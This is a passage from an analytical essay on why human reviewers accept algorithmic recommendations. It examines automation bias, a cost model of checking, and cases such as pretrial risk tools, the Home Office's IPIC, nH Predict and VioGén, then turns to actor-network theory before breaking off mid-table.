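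A similar pattern appears in real sentencing decisions in Virginia, where judges had a risk tool that identified offenders suitable for an alternative to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that race predicted when judges departed from its advice, with black offenders getting longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against an out-group may explain this, but the data can't show what any particular judge was thinking. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that the judges didn't have to record their discretionary choices in a form others could assess, so the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study.

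### Newer work on long-term reliance

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but a reviewer may use the same software for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that, over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

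This agrees with Bainbridge's concern, but not every kind of experience has this effect. In the psychiatry experiment, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning systems followed the recommendations less, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. General knowledge of such systems may make people more sceptical, even though daily use of one that is usually right makes them less watchful.

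In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own", as quoted in The Straits Times. This differs from default acceptance, in which a reviewer may privately disagree with the score. A caseworker who has surrendered would sincerely say she agreed with it, so her employer couldn't find the problem by asking her.

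Concern about automation bias is mostly old, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the term with "cognitive debt" and "cognitive dependence" among recent names for the effects of sustained AI use. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Clicking "accept" on a long queue of scores seems likely to have the same effect, though that is an inference from a different kind of work.

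### Judges who depart from the score

Judges depart from risk scores too often for automation bias to be as strong in courts as it was in the flight experiment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Stevenson and Doleac also found that a risk tool's influence on judges in Virginia declined over time.

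The first randomised field trial in a court tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American judges use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Across the trial's 1,891 cases, their rates of false alarms and missed reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score.

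A 70 percent agreement rate doesn't show how much the tool influenced judges, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. If judges who never saw the recommendations would have matched them in 65 of 100 cases, the tool would have changed about five decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges. They note that good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States.

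A recommendation can still matter a great deal in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a change in Kentucky. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges there already saw a risk score for each case, and from June 2011 they also got a recommendation, but only if the score was below a cut-off. A change in their behaviour could therefore come from the recommendation, since they already had the score.

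In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say she followed the official advice. This is closer to default acceptance than to automation bias, since the judge may not have changed her mind about the defendant. Whoever chose the cut-off therefore also influenced these decisions.

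Albright's result is compatible with judges often overriding the advice. They may ignore it when they feel strongly about a case and rely on it otherwise. An average over all cases would then show a modest effect, even if the advice often determined the outcome in close cases.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the 62 judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent, only about six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness in the working-paper version. The judges were all in one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

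Most of these judges thus had causal influence over who went to jail but little effective control. Both the better and the weaker judges had information that the algorithm didn't use, but the better ones appear to have used the more relevant parts of it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that was a weak predictor of misconduct.

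An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) suggests why this is difficult. It found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent.

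An algorithm's recommendations aren't always better than a person's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment with judges' own decisions on cash bail and found that the tool's recommendations had higher rates of error and false alarms. Overriding that tool more often could improve decisions.

Neither the algorithm nor the judge fully controls the outcome in these courts. Judges often reject the algorithm's advice, and their decisions take effect. But many judges exercise this discretion without improving the result, and a recommendation can change what they do in close cases even when it contains no new information.

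Judges are also unusual reviewers because, unlike junior caseworkers, they have high status and hear from lawyers on both sides. The closest evidence on caseworkers comes from a child maltreatment hotline, where a software fault sometimes caused staff to see the wrong risk score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, but staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They evidently used other information about the families, so the tool influenced their judgement without simply replacing it.

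### Ways to reduce the bias, and their costs

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But in an experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. It's much harder to learn to notice that an instruction is missing than to learn to check one that appears.

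Crews of two missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. An agency that requires two signatures may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if the second person sees the same score.

A more promising change is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the output. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. In Allegheny, where the call screener has to click to generate a score, the county could ask her to record a recommendation first. The county could then also track how often the score changes her mind.

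Barot favours these arrangements but warns that they can make the system less useful. A reviewer who has made a decision before seeing the score may find it hard to change her mind, and may try to argue the score away. The approach works best when the reviewer is still unsure. It also takes longer, since she has to study every case properly.

Another arrangement has the person and the system judge each case separately, with a third party resolving disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from whom. Suppose the reviewer is right in 80 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the system in 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated:

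- both are right in 720 cases
- both are wrong in 20 cases, which nobody catches
- they disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of those

If the third party resolves 85 percent of the disagreements correctly, 39 remain wrong, and the total number of errors falls to 59, compared with 100 for the system alone. But the office must pay for 260 extra reviews. The third party must also be right in more than 69 percent of the disagreements to improve on the system alone, because siding with the system every time would be right in 69 percent of them. The benefit is smaller if the reviewer and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

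Designers can also slow reviewers down with measures that make them think before they can accept an output, such as a delay or a compulsory question. This is called cognitive forcing. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in this kind of friction at important moments. But in the experiment with 2,784 people, participants made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort. If an agency asks for a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees, it therefore discourages disagreement instead of hasty acceptance. If the question appears in every case, reviewers may answer it as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

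Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Lumbroso, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad, so showing a reviewer why a family scored 19 may not help the reviewer spot a bad reason.

The form of the explanation matters. Lumbroso reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) got the same poor result from displays of how much each factor contributed to the output, but that examples people could use in their own reasoning improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with language models. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while a source people could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped.

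A chart showing "previous reports: high" would probably just make the score look well founded to a caseworker. A link to the three previous reports, with the dates and the name of the same neighbour on each, would give her something to check. Spatola adds that explanations help only if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. A caseworker with a few seconds per case may not read even a good explanation.

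An agency could also include cases with known wrong outputs in reviewers' training, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, to show them what a failure looks like. Mixing such cases into everyday work could keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She also mentions a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

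In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested whether reviewers take more care when the public is watching by studying judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct had hardly changed.

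## Default acceptance built into the work

A reviewer with no automation bias may still accept nearly everything. She may know that the software makes mistakes, but checking takes time, disagreeing takes longer, and she may never face consequences for a wrong acceptance. This default acceptance results from how the deployer has set up her job, so a training course on psychological bias won't remove it.

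### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong and C the cost of checking it. Correcting a mistake is worth V to the reviewer, but she has to spend J on justifying the correction. If all the costs and benefits are in minutes of her own effort, checking pays only if

p × (V − J) > C

Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases. The reviewer is willing to spend 60 minutes to correct a mistake, a rejection takes 15 minutes to justify, and a check takes 10 minutes. Her expected gain from checking a case is 0.05 × (60 − 15) = 2.25 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes the check takes, so she does better by accepting every case without reading it.

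She isn't indifferent to mistakes in this example, since she would give up an hour to correct one. But she has to check 20 files on average to find one, which takes 200 minutes. Changing one number at a time shows what would make her check:

| Change | Expected gain (minutes) | Cost of checking (minutes) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 10 | No |
| She needn't justify a rejection | 3 | 10 | No |
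| A check takes 2 minutes | 2.25 | 2 | Yes |
| The system is wrong in 25 percent of cases | 11.25 | 10 | Yes |
| A correction is worth 240 minutes to her | 11.25 | 10 | Yes |

Dropping the justification isn't enough here, because most of the reviewer's time goes into looking for the mistake. The justification matters more once she has noticed one, perhaps because she remembers the family from last year. She then only has to compare the value of correcting it (V) with the time needed to justify the change (J). If it's late on a Friday and a correction is worth only 10 minutes of her time, she will let a known mistake stand rather than spend 15 minutes justifying the change.

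V is what the correction is worth to the reviewer, which may be far less than it is worth to the person whose file she is reviewing. If we valued the harm of a needless investigation at 1,000 minutes, a check would be worth 0.05 × (1,000 − 15) = 49.25 minutes. That is almost five times as long as the check takes, so the public would want the reviewer to make it, even though she has no reason of her own to do so.

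A sensible reviewer would check some cases and not others. Suppose 100 cases in 1,000 look odd at a glance, and 30 of those are wrong. The other 900 look ordinary, and 20 of those are wrong. If catching an error is worth 45 minutes, checking an odd case is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 minutes on average and checking an ordinary one is worth only 1 minute, so she checks only the odd ones. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors and accepts 97 percent of the outputs.

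The model resembles Aghion and Tirole's, in which a good adviser gives the boss less reason to investigate, but it also makes disagreeing burdensome. It leaves out a lot, including the chance that a check misses the mistake, which makes checking less attractive. It also omits duty, which leads many caseworkers to read files whether or not they gain from it. The model shows only that the deployer can make near-total acceptance the easiest course without ordering anyone to accept.

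### IPIC: a reason to reject, none to accept

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out migrants for enforcement action. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International that analyses training manuals the ministry released under freedom of information law. The complaint presents one side's case, but it draws on the ministry's own documents, many of them heavily redacted.

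IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions and then recommend what officials might do next. It doesn't learn from past cases. The ministry piloted the first three rules in 2016 and has since added others. As far as Privacy International can tell, the recommendations cover actions such as preparing people for removal, detaining them when they report to the authorities, and passing their details to other public bodies, which may then stop their benefits or charge them for hospital treatment.

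The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) explains how managers can filter recommendations and allocate them to work groups before a caseworker opens a file. The filters can include or exclude particular ages and nationalities, and a "get next" function sets the order in which cases reach the caseworker. The Home Office has used filters to find people suitable for a charter flight, according to its equality assessment.

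The caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. If she accepts, she gives no reason. If she rejects, she has to choose one from a drop-down menu. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* calls this an "explanation", but for removal cases a box for further comments is optional, so she need not write anything. Rules for sharing data with other agencies appear to require more if her reason isn't on the list. (Polish job centres had a comparable rule for changing an unemployed person's profile.)

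Clicking on a menu takes seconds, but a caseworker who rejects a recommendation also has to update the ministry's other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. The Home Office collects reasons for rejections to find faults in the rules or the data, which is a respectable purpose. It could find more of the faults that matter by also asking for reasons in a sample of acceptances, since a faulty rule does most harm when staff accept its results.

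In removal cases, a caseworker also has less time to change an acceptance (5 days) than a rejection (20 days). The same limits apply to tracing absconders and to digital reporting, in which migrants on bail report to the authorities electronically. For people whom the ministry has refused status under the EU Settlement Scheme, both kinds of decision take effect when the next weekly batch of recommendations arrives.

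Privacy International regards the unequal limits as another nudge towards acceptance. This is less convincing than its point about reasons, because a caseworker who can withdraw a rejection for 20 days may feel freer to reject. The limits matter more for the migrant, because a caseworker who realises her mistake after a week can no longer change a wrongly accepted recommendation on that screen, but still has almost two weeks to accept one she wrongly rejected.

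Reading the file properly probably takes more effort than either of these. The manuals include instructions to look at IPIC and two other databases, but according to Privacy International they contain no clear guidance on which facts to look for or how to weigh them. To detain someone lawfully, an official must consider how soon removal is likely, what risk the person poses and how vulnerable they are. In the model's terms, C is high, and it is highest in the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

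An internal evaluation of IPIC recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Staff may have become less critical, or the recommendations may have improved, and the published summary doesn't show which. The evaluation also found that staff chose the catch-all reason "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. The list may have lacked the right reasons, or staff in a hurry may have chosen the option that needed the least thought.

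### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, not decisions, and that a member of staff considers each one. Its evidence is recorded in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling. The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and has "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework systems.

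That last point weakens the case against IPIC somewhat. If the caseworker has to enter the action herself, accepting also creates work for her, and a lazy reviewer might prefer to reject. In digital reporting, for example, staff have to set the person up on the system after accepting. But this step only delays the action unless the person who enters it reviews the merits again.

Even without targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, caseworkers may face other pressures. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", though it gives no figures for how long caseworkers spend on each recommendation. A daily case quota would favour acceptance even if managers had no preference, because carefully rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it unread.

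One manual tells managers to inform the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", but no published number defines "too many". This instruction might be ordinary quality control, because a high rejection rate is a sign of a bad rule. However, a very low rate could mean that files are going unread, and Privacy International cites no matching instruction about too many acceptances. Managers in the same part of the system do check samples of both accepted and rejected cases, and can reverse either decision.

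The commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but only in deciding which documents the public could see. Privacy International filed its data protection complaint later, on 18 August 2025. It wants the commissioner to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with IPIC and a related tool, or at least to make it comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the commissioner was investigating. As of mid-2026, neither Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* nor its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* recorded a ruling.

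### A missing option in the tagging reviews

A reviewer may also accept an output because the software offers no better option, as with the related Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It was used to review the tracking of people on immigration bail who wore a GPS ankle tag. Every three months, a caseworker had to decide whether tracking was still appropriate. She entered details such as missed appointments and flat batteries, and the tool recommended either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner.

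The tool could not recommend ending tracking. Under the training materials, caseworkers were supposed to consider that possibility, but the tool had no form for it. For a change of device, it supplied prewritten reasoning in the caseworker's voice: "I have decided it is proportionate". A caseworker who wanted to end someone's tracking had to work out and write the whole argument herself.

According to Privacy International's reading of the manuals, the checks on the official's work also favoured the stricter decision. An authorising officer could send the case back if she moved someone to a handheld tracker, but if she kept the ankle tag on, she got only a report and any feedback. Keeping the tag on was therefore less likely to create more work for her.

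Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews. Privacy International says tracking ended altogether in 0.9 percent of reviews in a three-month period when staff used the tool in every case, which would be about 16 people. This figure doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the law requires electronic monitoring of people facing deportation unless it is impractical or would breach their human rights, so even diligent reviewers might end tracking for few people. A comparison with reviews done without the tool would be much better evidence.

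The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International disputes this, citing a 2024 letter in which the ministry told a migrant's lawyers that a "support tool" had contributed to a review.

### nH Predict: a target for following the forecast

The alleged pressure at UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, came from a target. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Case managers followed their progress, and the company's doctors formally decided when to stop paying.

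In November 2023, the news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the forecast, down from an earlier goal of 3 percent. STAT also reported that employees who strayed from the forecasts risked discipline or dismissal.

Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each forecast to stay 20 days, for a total of 1,000 days. If she has to meet the goal across her whole caseload, she has 10 days to spare. One patient with an infected wound who needs 10 extra days uses all of them, and any further extension has to be offset by a shorter stay for someone else. If the goal applies to each patient separately, she has less than five hours to spare per patient. So even if she has formal authority to recommend a longer stay, she could have almost no practical freedom to do it.

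A target like this also makes it harder to find out whether the forecasts are accurate. If the software predicts 20 days and the company stops paying on day 20, most patients will leave around day 20. The prediction then looks accurate in the data, even for a patient who needed 30 days.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor might sign each refusal after considering the official criteria, while the tool's forecast determines which cases reach the doctor and when.

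In November 2023, the families of two dead patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota, named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. They allege that the company used the software in place of doctors' judgement and overrode the patients' own physicians. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go ahead. The contract claim rests partly on plan documents that promised clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

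The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of patients' appeals that succeeded, and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If both figures held for 10,000 denials, patients would file 20 appeals and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials. If the two denials upheld on appeal were correct, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

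Someone with a strong case, a determined relative and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal than someone who is confused and alone, so the reversal rate could be higher than the error rate among all denials. An appeal may also succeed because the family sent in new records, and the first decision might have been reasonable given what the company knew. A reversal also concerns the company's refusal to pay, which isn't the same as the software's forecast.

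If the alleged reversal figures are right, denials were often overturned when someone outside the usual process reviewed them. A company could estimate its true error rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

### VioGén: a score that officers could only raise

Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about matters such as threats, weapons and earlier assaults. The software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. The officer could then raise the level but not lower it.

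A 2014 study found that officers kept the software's level in about 95 percent of cases. Officers had to keep a level even if they thought it was too high, so the figure includes cases where they agreed with the software and cases where they were only following the rule. The high rate is therefore not necessarily a sign of strong automation bias.

Suppose an officer in Spain with perfect judgement assesses 1,000 women, and the software sets the level too low for 60 of them and too high for another 60. She raises the first 60 but has to leave the others because she can't lower a level, so her acceptance rate is 94 percent. If she could also lower levels, it would be 88 percent. Her acceptance rate would make it look as if she nearly always follows the software, even though she corrects every error she is allowed to.

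The rule has a sensible purpose, because a woman whose level is too low may be killed, while a level that is too high mostly wastes police time. It also prevents an officer under pressure from reducing her workload by lowering a woman's level. But patrols are limited, so visiting a woman whose risk is overstated may mean that another woman doesn't get a visit. Ohio's child welfare agencies have a similar one-way rule.

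Raising the level also had drawbacks. A higher level commits the force to more protective measures, so an officer who raises it makes more work for her colleagues. She also gives up the protection of having followed the result if something goes wrong. These are plausible reasons for default acceptance, but the acceptance rate alone can't show how many officers acted on them.

The officer has more influence than the 95 percent suggests, because she supplies the answers. If she records a threat as serious rather than vague, the software may produce a higher level without any override. One officer might work back from the level she wants, and another might ask the questions so hastily that the woman never mentions the gun, but neither would appear in a count of overrides.

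Spain introduced a successor, VioGén 2, in 2025. The 95 percent acceptance rate describes the older system more than a decade ago, so it can't be applied to the new one.

### Who sets the levers, and what happens when they change

The reviewer controls hardly any of the pressures in these four systems. The deployer controls most of them, and lawmakers, courts and the public control some.

| Lever | Who usually sets it | Example |
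|---|---|---|
| Justification | The deployer and the designers of its screens | Reasons for rejecting an IPIC recommendation, but not for accepting one |
| Available options | The deployer, sometimes under a legal rule | VioGén levels that officers could raise but not lower |
| Time per case | The deployer's managers, within their budget | A daily caseload |
| Targets | Senior managers | The reported 1 percent goal at naviHealth |
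| Blame for overrides | Line managers, courts, the press and voters | Alleged discipline for straying from a forecast |
| Appeals | Lawmakers, and deployers who decide what to tell people | An alleged appeal rate of 0.2 percent |

The best-supported explanation is the effort of disagreeing, and the evidence for it includes the experiment on checking data labels. A change at Britain's borders suggests that extra effort deters officials too. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes how the Home Office replaced a border information system with Helios in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected wrong records in the old system in real time, but Helios had no proper way to report them.

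Border staff could no longer change records themselves, and their instructions told them to leave personal information out of any report, which made it practically impossible to say whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, they sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The ministry admitted that other staff may not have reported problems because they didn't know how. Some travellers were held for extra checks because of wrong information.

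The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 problems, and the ministry had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Staff filed an average of at least 40 reports a day, compared with about 9 a day in the first ten days of Helios. The comparison is rough because some of the later reports may have concerned a backlog of old mistakes, and reporting a wrong record isn't the same as overriding a recommendation. Even so, staff had evidently been noticing errors that they had no practical way to correct. A regulator who saw only the low number of reports in 2024 might have concluded that the data were good or the staff complacent.

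The effect of time per case is harder to judge because studies of time pressure have given mixed results, but a tight enough limit can make proper checking impossible. A caseworker with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, enough for a 10-minute check. With 60 cases she has 8 minutes, so she can check some files properly only by neglecting others. Hiring more staff would solve this, and a better screen might too. If the three facts that most often reveal a mistake appeared beside the score, a check might take 2 minutes instead of 10, and in the model that reduction alone makes checking worthwhile.

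The case for blaming targets rests mostly on logic. STAT's reporting describes a target growing stricter, but a fair test would compare similar case managers with and without one. An employer could also set a better target by rewarding reviewers for the share of wrong outputs they catch in an audited sample, which would give them no reason to favor accepting or overriding. Rewarding overrides themselves would be a mistake, because reviewers could add to their count by rejecting good recommendations.

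Blame encourages acceptance mainly because it falls more heavily on overrides. If something terrible happens after a reviewer overrides the score, she has to explain why she thought she knew better, whereas if she accepted it, she followed the procedure. Suppose one override in five later goes badly, through no fault of hers, and leads to 300 minutes of inquiries. That is 60 minutes per override on average, which cancels out everything a correction was worth to her, even before counting the time she spends writing a justification. She would then accept outputs that she was fairly sure were wrong.

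The research on American judges fits this account. Recommendations may have shielded judges in Kentucky from blame, and judges elsewhere were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain when an election was near. More public scrutiny may therefore lead reviewers to accept more recommendations rather than check them better. An employer could reduce the imbalance by judging both acceptances and overrides on what the reviewer knew at the time, and by asking the same questions when either turns out badly.

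Appeals can give reviewers more reason to check, because they bring wrong acceptances back to the office. Suppose a successful appeal creates 600 minutes of extra work for the reviewer. If only 0.2 percent of wrong acceptances lead to a successful appeal, this adds just 1.2 minutes to the value of a correction. If half of them did, it would add 300 minutes, and the expected gain from a check would rise to 0.05 × (60 + 300 − 15) = 17.25 minutes, well above the 10 minutes the check takes.

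People can't challenge a recommendation they have never heard of, and Privacy International says the Home Office gives migrants no specific information about IPIC. It also cites an estimate that 57 percent of people claiming asylum had no legal aid representative as of November 2024. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. A migrant may contest a wrong decision to detain him, but nobody appeals when a caseworker wrongly rejects a recommendation against him. If appeals were easy and common, a cautious caseworker might switch from accepting recommendations by default to rejecting them by default.

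## Distributed agency and actor-network theory

Distributed agency is the view that several people, rules and devices produce an action together. The Home Office, for example, influenced its caseworkers partly through a drop-down menu and a time limit, and Spain's police influenced officers through software that let them change a risk level in only one direction. The officials who chose these arrangements influenced decisions they weren't present for. If agency is distributed in this way, asking whether the caseworker or the software made a decision leaves out much of what shaped it.

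### People and equipment as one system

A related but older and more practical idea comes from research on factories and mines. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute, a social research organisation in London, published a study of British coal mines that had introduced mechanical cutters and conveyor belts. Small teams had previously done the whole job of getting coal and largely supervised themselves. The new "longwall" method spread dozens of men along one coal face and divided the work by shift. One shift cut into the coal, another moved the conveyor forward and another loaded the coal. If one shift did its part badly, the next had to cope with the results. The men blamed each other and stayed away from work, and output suffered.

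Trist and other colleagues later studied teams that used much the same machines but divided the tasks among themselves, and these teams did better. Evidently the machines hadn't determined how people had to work. Trist's group called a workplace a sociotechnical system, meaning that its people and equipment affect each other too much to be studied or designed separately.

Suppose two child welfare offices buy the same scoring system. In one, call screeners discuss doubtful reports with a colleague before they look at the score. In the other, each screener works alone through a queue of forty reports. The software would test as equally accurate in both offices, though outcomes for families might be quite different.

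Sociotechnical researchers still treated people and equipment as two kinds of thing that managers should fit together. Actor-network theory doesn't start from that division.

### Actants and delegation

The sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory in the 1980s. Researchers use it to trace how people and things become linked so that they act together, without assuming beforehand which of them matter. *Exploring Actor-Network Theory in the Investigation of Algorithms* (Storms, 2019), a short workshop paper, describes it as more a method than a theory. Under this approach, researchers should explain the line between human and non-human instead of starting from it.

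In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) defines an actant as anything that acts, and an actor as whatever people treat as the source of an action. In a child welfare office, the actants include the caseworker, the score, the screen and the rule about how long old reports stay on file. The record of the decision names only the caseworker, which makes her the actor.

One of Latour's examples is a sixteenth-century meat roaster in a hospital kitchen in Beaune, France. A little mechanical man turns a small handle and appears to rotate the spit, but a heavy stone drives it after a cook winds up the mechanism. As a child, Latour liked to believe that the little man did the work, even though he had seen his father wind it up. A reviewer who provides only nominal oversight is in much the same position as the little man, appearing to control a decision that the algorithm makes, although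 most reviewers can at least reject its recommendation.

Delegation means handing a task to another person or to a thing. Latour's main example is a door that visitors to a Paris building kept leaving open in winter. The occupants could try to train every visitor to close it, hire a porter or install a mechanical door-closer. A porter costs money and may fall asleep any day, while a door-closer needs little more than installation and some oil.

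The device also requires certain behavior from its users, which Latour calls prescription. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to be quick. A hydraulic closer shuts it more gently but stores energy from each person's push, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews couldn't open the door without help.

In Latour's other well-known example, from *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991), a hotel wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk, but the guests have other things on their minds. Keymolen explains that attaching a weight to the key may persuade them to return it. A guest needn't care about the hotel's problem to want the weight out of her pocket. Default acceptance of an algorithm's recommendation can work in the same way, because a caseworker who wants to get home on time may do what her managers want without sharing their aims.

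Organisations can choose how much to rely on people's cooperation. Latour describes how a road authority can put up a warning sign, add a dummy that waves a red flag, or build a bump that will wreck the suspension of any car that doesn't slow down. A county that wants more investigations of high-risk families could send its staff a memo, put a reminder on the screen, make investigation the default, or remove the option to decline. Each measure depends less on the supervisor's agreement than the one before. Allegheny County made investigation the default but kept the option to decline.

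Latour suggests finding out what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without Allegheny's score, a call screener would have to search the county's records and weigh the facts herself for each report. She wouldn't have time, so the score brings in facts that might otherwise have had no effect on the decision. But people can be wrong about what would have happened, a weakness in the method that Latour concedes the sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out to him. A real comparison, such as Albright's study of bail recommendations in Kentucky, is better evidence.

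### Scripts and the people who depart from them

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich, one of Latour's colleagues, introduced the term "script" for the assumptions about users that designers build into an object. Just as a film script sets out roles and a scene, an object sets out who will use it and what they can do with it. In one of her examples, the designers of a solar lighting kit for developing countries used non-standard connections to stop users from tampering with it, which also made the kit hard for local electricians to adapt.

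A form is a script in this sense. Suppose a caseworker has to record the type of allegation, the age of the youngest child and the number of earlier reports. If the menu's only option for a dirty home is "neglect", a messy kitchen and a dangerous one get the same entry. The form may have no field for recording that a caller hesitated before every answer. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on self-learning algorithms in public administration, points out that these algorithms force data into categories even when the data is ambiguous. A reviewer who opens the file a year later can't recover the ambiguity. The form's designers have therefore limited both what the model can use and what a later reviewer can know.

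Users don't always follow the script. Latour's car sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt, so he had a mechanic disconnect the alarm. Engineers then designed a belt that straps the driver in as the door closes. Latour uses the term "antiprogram" for behaviour that a device has to counter.

Staff who work with algorithms have antiprograms too. In *How should we theorize algorithms?*, Lee and Björklund Larsen describe Philip Roscoe's study of an algorithm that helps allocate donor kidneys in Britain. Hospital staff can game the algorithm to help a patient they consider worthy, and they can also use it to escape a heart-wrenching decision, but a count of overrides would not capture either practice.

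A script also determines who can change what. Anyone may add paper to Latour's photocopier, but it has a label with instructions to call the secretary for toner, and some of its parts are sealed. In Allegheny, the call screeners, who speak to the callers, have the least power to change the system. They can flag a score that looks wrong, while a supervisor can decline an investigation, and only the county and its contractors can change the model.

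### Translation: the scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In actor-network theory, translation is the process by which one party gets others to accept roles in a project and see it as serving their own interests. Callon's classic 1986 study followed three marine researchers who wanted to save the declining scallop stocks of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They had learned in Japan that scallop larvae could attach to collectors in the water and grow there safely. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same. The researchers also needed the cooperation of the fishermen and of other scientists.

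Callon divided the process into four moments. The last column applies them to an imaginary county that introduces a scoring system.

| Moment | What happens | In the bay | In the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematisation | One group defines the problem so that others need its answer | The researchers argue that the future of the fishery depends on whether the larvae will attach themselves | Data scientists argue that the agency misses dangerous cases because nobody can weigh all the records |
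| Interessement | The group puts arrangements in place that hold others to their roles | The researchers hang collectors in the water and meet the fishermen | Managers sign contracts, connect databases and put the score on the screen |
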